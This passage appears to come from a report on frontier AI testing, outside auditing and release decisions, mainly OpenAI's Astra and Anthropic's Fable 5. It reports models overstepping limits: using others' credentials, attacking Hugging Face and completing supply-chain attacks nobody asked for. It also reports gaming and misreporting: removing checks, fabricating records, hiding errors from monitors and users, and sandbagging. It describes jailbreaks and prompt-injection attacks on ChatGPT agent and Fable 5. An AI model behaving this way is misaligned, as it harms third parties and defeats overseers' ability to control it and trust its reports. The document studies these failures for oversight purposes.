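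OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring of training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which AI agents with large computing budgets search for failures. These audits have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in their way and fabricated records without telling the user. They can uncover faults nobody had thought to test for, but they do not estimate how common those faults are.

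OpenAI also extended its monitoring to most public use of Astra as an agent. The monitor can pause a conversation when it detects a serious problem, but it runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be over before the monitor intervenes.

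## Bringing in outside testers

OpenAI ran most of the tests of Astra itself, decided what counted as a failure and chose what to publish. Outside testers have less reason to want a good result, and they may look for failures that the developer never considered. But the 2023 commitments let the developer decide who tests the model, which version testers get, what they can see, how long they have, whether it pays them and what they may publish. Any of these decisions can cause even a skilled and honest tester to miss a danger.

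### Who tests, and which version

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outsiders. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside group tests the model with its own methods. Such groups tested how well GPT-5 worked alone on long tasks, whether it deceived its overseers, whether it could plan laboratory work and how good it was at cyber attacks. Each group tends to find the kind of problem it specialises in, so a cybersecurity firm would probably not have noticed that GPT-4o flattered its users.

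In a method review, outsiders check the developer's own work instead of repeating it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained them to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few outsiders have the computing power and skill to do this, so OpenAI showed reviewers its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the retraining in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such reviewers can recognise a bad method, but they have to trust the results the company shows them.

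OpenAI also asks individual experts to try a model on problems from their own field. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it gave specialists a version that refused nothing and had them work through biological scenarios of their own design. The specialists then judged how much the model would help an expert and how much it would help a novice. They may well overestimate the help to novices, because an expert can fill a gap in an answer without noticing it.

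Another developer can also do the testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models, and Anthropic found that OpenAI's models could respond better to attempts at misuse. Rivals have expertise and computing power that few other testers can match. However, they compete with the company they are judging, and tests of released models come too late to affect the release.

Which version of a model outsiders test matters as much as who tests it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, put questions to OpenAI for its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). OpenAI said it gave outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model, which are copies saved during training, and then the final candidates for launch. The testers included the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo Research.

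An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but it may lack abilities that the finished model has. The final candidate is the right model to test, but testers get it close to launch, when a delay is most disruptive. Testers who get both can also see whether a problem is growing. Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its pre-release checkpoints and with other recent OpenAI models, according to its *Scheming research*. Even testers with both versions can miss faults that come from the filters, tools or default instructions that the company adds afterwards.

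### What the tester can see

| Access | What a tester can find out | What a tester can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product responds to users and attackers | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| A version with fewer safeguards | What the model can do at its best | Whether the product's safeguards would stop it |
| The model's written reasoning | Signs of cheating, deliberate failure or recognising a test | Motives that the model leaves out of its reasoning |
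| Training and monitoring records | How a behaviour arose and whether it has happened in real work | Events that the company did not record or share |
| Staff | Doubts, abandoned tests and failures that nobody wrote down | Anything employees are afraid to tell an outsider |

For GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology and cybersecurity testers versions of the model with and without safeguards, and it let several other groups read the model's reasoning. Where necessary, it also agreed not to keep the testers' data. This protects the testers and keeps their tests useful, because a developer that keeps the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident.

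The first two kinds of access are enough to test a product for many kinds of misuse, but not to assess what a model does inside the company. Nobody using the public version of ChatGPT could have discovered that OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues for assessors who work inside the developer. It argues that risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, while outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release.

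More access also brings more risk, because a tester with an unprotected model could leak it or lose control of it during a test. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during exercises that an outside company had built. Working on the developer's premises reduces the risk of a leak, since sensitive material need not leave the building, but it makes the tester more dependent on the developer.

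### Time, pay and permission to publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for some earlier ones. Employees worried that they could not complete the tests properly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

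A computer can run a fixed set of questions overnight. But outside testers often have to build a suitable harness, learn how an unfamiliar model behaves and investigate strange results. If they run out of time, they are likely to understate what the model can do.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers from METR and Redwood Research initially had two days on site, and six in total after two more invitations. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The inquiry still established a great deal about how the agents in the attack had worked together, and readers can judge how far to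 trust it because the researchers disclosed these problems.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, either in money or by covering the cost of using its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but a tester who hopes for another contract still has a reason to avoid offending the company. A tester who declines payment avoids this problem but may have fewer staff.

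The strictest terms concerned publication. In contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, testers had to get written approval before publishing anything. The terms of the agreement were confidential, and so were the results of tests on any model still unreleased on the planned publication date. A company that held back a model because outside testers had found it dangerous could therefore also stop them from publishing their findings.

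OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several substantial reports have passed it, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on the earlier model o1, but readers cannot tell what the testers would have published without the review. Under the terms in one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, though by then the company will usually have replaced the model.

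OpenAI set out new principles for outside assessors in September 2026. They include time for the company to fix problems before the assessor publishes, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible when the assessor finds a jailbreak that criminals could copy, but it is harder to justify when the assessor finds that the company's tests were inadequate, because customers need to know this while deciding whether to use the product.

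### Four levels of assurance

Two reports can both truthfully describe "independent testing" even if one team spent a weekend with a chatbot and the other spent months reading internal records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a scale to distinguish them. Their four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

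- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditors more non-public information. They rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** goes further in both respects, with fewer assumptions taken for granted and more of the company's systems and processes under examination.
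- **AAL-4** is the highest level, at which the auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the most advanced. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They do not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet.

The levels measure the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the product. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company is reckless. An AAL-1 audit that finds nothing wrong may have missed whatever the company left out, and the scale is useful because it makes that possibility explicit. At present, an outsider who reads a favourable audit has to assume that the company did not seriously mislead the auditors, because only an AAL-4 audit would rule out such deception.

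Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, such as the research prototype in the Hugging Face attack. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion expire when those conditions change. A new version, a new tool or a serious incident could therefore require another review.

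Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, another non-profit research group. These organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal, but they also know better than most what current audits miss. The proposal addresses this conflict of interest by calling for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and for a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry.

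### Testing by governments

Government testers don't need a developer's fees, and they can use classified information, which matters most for nuclear weapons. But in Britain and the United States, government testing before release happens only if developers agree to it.

Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers and has no power to block a release. The American institute has changed its name twice, first to CAISI and then to CAISSI. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the American institute would get early access to the company's next frontier model (The Decoder, *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*). That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models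 before and after release.

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, added a voluntary scheme that gives the US government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Thirty days is enough for written questions and many cyber tests, but an eight-week laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues would take too long.

The scheme's thresholds for cyber capabilities are classified, with good reason, because a detailed threshold could show attackers which abilities the government fears most. Classification also prevents the public from checking whether a company released a model that had crossed a threshold.

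The US government also asked companies not to share new models with the UK until the US had reviewed them, but reportedly reversed that request in October 2026. If the release date is fixed, a second tester who has to wait for the first has less time to test. Reducing the time for British testing would have been a loss, because British testers had already found serious weaknesses in American products.

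There are also doubts about CAISSI itself. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported on its budget, leadership and public silence. A government tester that publishes nothing can still persuade a developer to fix a fault, but the public then has only the developer's word that the test took place and that the fault is gone.

### What outside tests have found and changed

The clearest case of outside testing leading to a repair came in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and use software for a person. OpenAI gave CAISI, as the American centre was then called, early access so its researchers could learn how the system worked. They later attacked the released product and found two new security flaws. The flaws allowed an attacker to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

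At first OpenAI's other protections seemed to make the flaws useless. The researchers then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. Conventional security testing or a test of the model alone would probably have missed this attack, because it depended on both the software and the model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

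AISI worked on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unprotected versions and non-public details of the safeguards, and the institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its filters or enforcing its policies better. Most of this work would have been much slower through the public interface.

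AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra produced the best example of an outside result that disagrees with the developer's own. The institute ran the model in a simulation without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous cyber activity. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through software or a service the victim relies on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task's limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

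In OpenAI's tests of everyday agent behaviour, Astra seemed better behaved than Sol. One likely reason AISI's results differ is that they count completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. A weaker model's failed attacks do no damage, so a more capable model can be less inclined to break rules and still do more harm when it breaks them.

AISI's figure is most relevant to research and internal use, where a developer may run the model with fewer filters. It does not show how often the public product would attack someone, because that product has its classifiers on. Astra may also have recognised the simulation and assumed it could attack anything in it, but Anthropic's models made the same assumption about systems that turned out to be real. AISI reported the figure on 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

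### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside the developer, with access to internal systems and staff. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to bring in such assessors and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI also presented the programme as supporting its promise of independent assessment under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

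Two of the assessors published their own accounts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives OpenAI's terms for METR and Goodfire at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Scale | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors | Six people for four months | Only agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the employees it may talk to |
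| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the company's monitors | Two assessments intended | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | A continuing collaboration | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

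Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The last is the most doubtful, because Astra hid its deliberate errors well from a monitor when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI also found that Sol, during training, left notes advising future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

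To test these claims, Apollo's team will get relevant code and data, along with training records that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and will be able to question intermediate versions of the model. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. Such a rule is hard to enforce because assessors cannot easily judge why a company withheld something they have not seen.

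Apollo will publish two reports. It can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company dropped a test after a bad result. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but not what. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a strong influence over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

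Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many past transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They can request more, and Transluce will report what they asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

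Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing and equipment costs and must approve each team member. OpenAI can request redactions to the public report, but the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full version. The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If it found that such a model behaved like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, it could tell the committee but not the public.

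METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, read monitoring records and experiment with different versions of the model. This is a good way to find failures that OpenAI's tests missed, but it cannot show much about other training runs. OpenAI acknowledged that the work is narrower than what METR proposed in October.

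Goodfire's role is further from an independent assessment. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but researchers who have helped fix a model are not the best people to judge whether it is safe.

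### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI has not provided the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Von Arx's comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

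Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI approves team members and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own posts support the main facts. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, and all three have said they fear the company is retreating from the promise.

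OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

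Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. METR's standard, published in October, was that outsiders should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. By that measure OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, even though the pilots give outsiders more access than they usually had before. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but likewise says they do not fulfil the pledge.

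OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and its employees' private messages. It already limits what assessors may publish, and it could protect much of this information that way while letting them see more. Readers can't see evidence redacted from a report, but the assessor can still take it into account. If the company also withholds the evidence from the assessor, the assessor's conclusion may be wrong.

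The pilots also leave a gap in what they assess. GovAI recommended that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment. OpenAI's four assessors concentrate on alignment and monitoring. Sandbox security is not the announced main task of any of them, although the Hugging Face attack began with a sandbox failure. GovAI also recommended continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, but Transluce has six weeks and Apollo four months. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

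Anthropic's pledge came before OpenAI's and was just as broad. When OpenAI named its assessors in mid-November, Boise State Public Radio reported only that Anthropic had said it would set up its programme. If that was still the case, Anthropic was behind OpenAI in carrying out its pledge. Outside access matters because Anthropic's first search of its own records missed one of the attacks by its models, and assessors with the same records could run their own search.

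Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the pilots began that embedded assessors at any company may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing models. Transluce cannot delay a release itself, but it can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which has that power.

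## Deciding whether to release

After the tests, the developer must decide whether to release the model, hold it back, or release it in a restricted form. The evidence is rarely complete, and the people who want to launch the model work for the same company as the people who worry about it. So it matters who makes the decision and what they do when the results are unclear.

### Who prepares the evidence and who decides

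OpenAI staff prepare two reports. The Capabilities Report gives the test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group reads both and can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes.

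Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a delegate decides after the advisory group makes its recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. The board can reverse the decision. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework or ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though the summary may leave out highly sensitive information.

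The advisers are not very independent of the person they advise, since leadership appoints them and their chair, and members serve one-year terms. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release but not the group's recommendation, so outsiders might never learn that leadership had overruled the group. In November 2026 OpenAI added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It wrote that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but did not require this.

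Someone also has to interpret the rules. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards its own framework required against a model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and said this model had not shown that ability. The framework mentions that condition when describing the risk but not when listing the required safeguards, so the critics seem to have the better reading. OpenAI's reading prevailed because nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question.

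At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to release a model. Under the policy that applied until February 2026, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, before going ahead. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 requires an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that reaches its critical capability levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features that such policies share, but neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind gives an outsider a veto.

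### What a safety case looks like

A safety case starts with one claim about how safe a system is, breaks it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and gives evidence for each. This makes it easier to see which part of the argument is weakest.

Suppose the main claim is that GPT-6 Astra does not meaningfully raise the risk of a severe cyber attack while its safeguards are on and only selected testers can use its most advanced cyber functions. A short case for it could combine the types of claim in OpenAI's framework with evidence from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and its system card:

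| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers cannot get dangerous help from the public version | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol; four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | Real attackers will not find better methods than the testers did |
| Monitoring stops those who do get help before they cause severe harm | Tests of how often monitors catch red-teamers, and records of how quickly staff fix known jailbreaks | Attackers do not divide the work among many accounts or several companies' models |
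| The selected testers will not misuse the advanced functions | Identity checks and existing relationships with these customers | Nobody steals a tester's account |
| Astra will not attack anyone on its own | Astra never attacked the decoy systems in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, while Sol tried to in 56% of runs | Astra behaves in real use as it did in the test |

The last row is probably the weakest. The UK AISI saw Astra complete attacks that nobody had asked for, although the cyber classifiers were off during those tests. Astra may also recognise a decoy. Someone who doubts this row can ask for specific evidence, such as records from internal use, instead of arguing about whether Astra is "safe".

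For weaker models, a developer could often rest its whole case on the claim that the model could not do serious harm. OpenAI cannot make that claim about Astra's cyber abilities, so every row depends on safeguards, trust in customers or the model's conduct, all of which are harder to measure than inability.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends the idea to models still in training. The company wants structured safety documents before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A weak safety case can still look convincing, because the people who write it choose the claims and may never think of the one that fails. It is therefore best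 to have a reviewer whose job is to attack the argument.

### The burden of proof

The same unclear test result can lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether the developer assumes the model has crossed the threshold unless it can rule that out, or assumes the model is below the threshold until someone shows otherwise.

Suppose a developer has decided in advance that a model may have reached its cyber threshold if it can solve 15% of a certain type of task. The new model solves 4 of 40, or 10%, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%. Because that interval includes 15%, a developer that has to rule out the danger adds safeguards or waits, while one that requires proof of danger releases the model as it is.

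More testing can settle the matter. If the model solved 40 of 400 tasks, the interval would shrink to about 7% to 13%, and both developers would conclude that the model was below the threshold. They would still be assuming that the testers brought out the model's full ability. If a model may be doing badly on purpose, OpenAI's framework recommends a conservative upper estimate of its ability.

Either rule will sometimes produce the wrong decision. A developer that wrongly releases a dangerous model may cause deaths or damage that nobody can undo. If it wrongly withholds a safe one, patients, researchers and network defenders lose a useful tool, and the developer loses revenue. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *D* the cost of releasing a dangerous model and *B* the cost of withholding a safe one. Withholding has the lower expected cost when

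*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or *p* > *B* / (*B* + *D*).

If wrongly releasing a model would do 99 times as much damage as wrongly withholding it, the developer should withhold it when the probability of danger exceeds 1%. If the two errors would be equally harmful, the threshold rises to 50%. This favours requiring stronger evidence of safety when the risk is biological weapons than when it is clumsy political jokes. Nobody knows accurately how much damage a wrong release would do, and a developer has a reason to underestimate it, because strangers would bear most of the damage while the company would bear much of the cost of waiting.

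OpenAI has generally applied the stricter rule to its most serious risks, and it has planned its cyber safeguards as though each new model could reach the High level. As models saturate the tests, however, developers can rule out fewer risks, until the strict rule applies to every new model. The threshold then no longer separates dangerous models from the rest, and the decision to release depends entirely on whether the safeguards are good enough.

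### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI applied the strict rule to Astra on the evening of 6 August 2026, when it concluded from new test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It reported this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and restricted Astra's access to networks and tools.

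Over the following weeks, OpenAI found direct evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for this proof before acting, it would have gone without the stronger protections for more than three weeks.

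OpenAI did not fully follow the strict rule. If a threshold counts as crossed whenever the company cannot rule it out, the halt in development that its framework requires at the Critical level should have begun on 7 August. OpenAI instead paused only some of the work, then continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI can reply that it had specified sufficient controls by then, but outsiders had no published standard for the Critical level to compare them with.

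The release that began on 3 September combined several options between releasing the model in full and withholding it. OpenAI delayed the model, trained it to refuse more cyber requests and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. It reserved the most advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and planned to expand access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

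These restrictions also inconvenience honest customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task that runs through the API, the connection for other companies' software, stops. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. It is reasonable to start with strict safeguards and loosen them later, because an attack can't be undone.

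### Limited customers and a shelved release

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. It gave selected organisations access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. This let defenders repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. But it left out the many small organisations that were not partners, and it gave Anthropic a great deal of influence over whose software became safer first.

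On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI named the model as an example of those it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Limiting release to trusted customers can keep a powerful tool from people who would misuse it, as with Mythos Preview, but it would have done little about this fault, because trusted customers cannot make an agent respect its limits. A developer can retrain such a model, restrict what it can access, or delay its release. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that its process can stop a commercially important product, even though the company controls every step.

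### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June, neither was available to anyone.

Anthropic switched off both models in response to an order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from the models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company cut off all customers because it could not check every user's nationality at once.

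The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Almost all of the public explanation therefore comes from Anthropic, which objected to the order.

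Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added hardly any risk. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It had said at launch that people would find some jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak would be more dangerous, but testers had found none in thousands of hours. Anthropic wrote that governments would essentially stop all new releases if they recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

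On this evidence, the order looks disproportionate. An export control was also a poor tool, since an American attacker could have used the same prompts. But the government had to act before anyone had finished comparing the models, and a bypass found three days after launch could have been the first sign of a worse problem. Anthropic itself believes that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

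Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The Commerce Department then lifted the remaining restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

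### Commercial pressure and the promise to pause

Developers decide whether to release a model while their competitors are releasing models too. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with a weaker one. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stopped alone could leave the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The argument has some force, because if a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, a pause by one company may delay the danger by only a few weeks.

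But a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic's new condition removes the obligation in that situation. Every other developer can use the same argument, so each may continue because the others do. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead. The argument is weaker for releases than for research, because a company can keep studying a model without selling it, though it still has to fund the research.

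Developers have sometimes slowed down voluntarily. After an agent got past network restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic delayed the early training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident. These pauses set the companies back, but no one could have enforced them. But in a lawsuit filed in November, California accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety, ITPro reports.

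A rule that applied to all developers would reduce the disadvantage a company faces if it pauses alone. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. The proposal would base these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the levels, and without enforcement a company that ignored them could still gain an advantage.

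### What continues after release

A release decision rests on evidence about one version of a product, certain uses of it, and the attacks known at the time. Any of these can change within weeks, so the developer has to keep checking whether its reasons for releasing the product still hold.

A developer first needs to notice problems. OpenAI looks for incidents through automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, and notices from regulators and the press. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which helps security but reduces privacy. It also takes reports from outsiders through a programme on HackerOne, where researchers report security flaws.

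The developer also has to retest after changes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies again if an update makes a model much more capable than expected. For models under the EU rules, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the public risk report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That saves work, but customers may keep using the older model long after its successor appears.

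Finally, the developer should decide before launch what would make it restrict or withdraw the product. Anthropic and several partners have proposed a scale for jailbreaks that could help. It rates each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, while a widely shared universal jailbreak would score high on most. A company could commit to switching off a function, or the whole model, if a jailbreak scored above a certain level.

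Withdrawal also has to be quick and practical. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o after an update made the model flatter users. It has since built a control room for research work that can stop further output from a model within 35 seconds of an order. Suddenly stopping a public product can do damage, for instance if a hospital or a security team relies on the model, so customers need a substitute. For example, when Fable 5's new filter blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to the older Opus 4.8. None of this is possible once a developer has published a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

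### The case for gradual release

The best argument for gradual release is that some faults appear only when many people use a product. If an agent deletes the wrong files once in 100,000 tasks, a developer that tests it on 5,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of seeing the error. In a limited release covering a million tasks, it should happen about ten times. Real users also try things that no tester imagined. A developer that starts small can correct a fault before it reaches everyone. OpenAI's framework therefore treats gradual expansion, with careful monitoring, as a safeguard in itself.

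Critics can reply that the developer learns about those ten failures because ten people lost their files. Most users never agreed to take part in an experiment, and some victims may not be users, such as Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The developer keeps the revenue and the knowledge, while others bear much of the risk. The developer can make this fairer by telling early users what it does not yet know, limiting what the product can do at first and compensating people the product harms.

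Gradual release is a sensible way to find mild, fairly common faults that the developer can fix, but not to find out whether a model can help someone start an epidemic, because even one such failure would be unacceptable. A trouble-free trial with trusted customers also reveals little about misuse, since the people most likely to attack or abuse the product are not among them. For those dangers, the developer needs strong evidence of safety before releasing the product to the public.

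## Publishing the results

Outsiders see little of the evidence behind a release beyond what the developer publishes in its system card. Commitment 6 requires such a report for significant new models, but a company could satisfy the wording with a few pages of percentages that nobody else can check.

### What a reader needs to know

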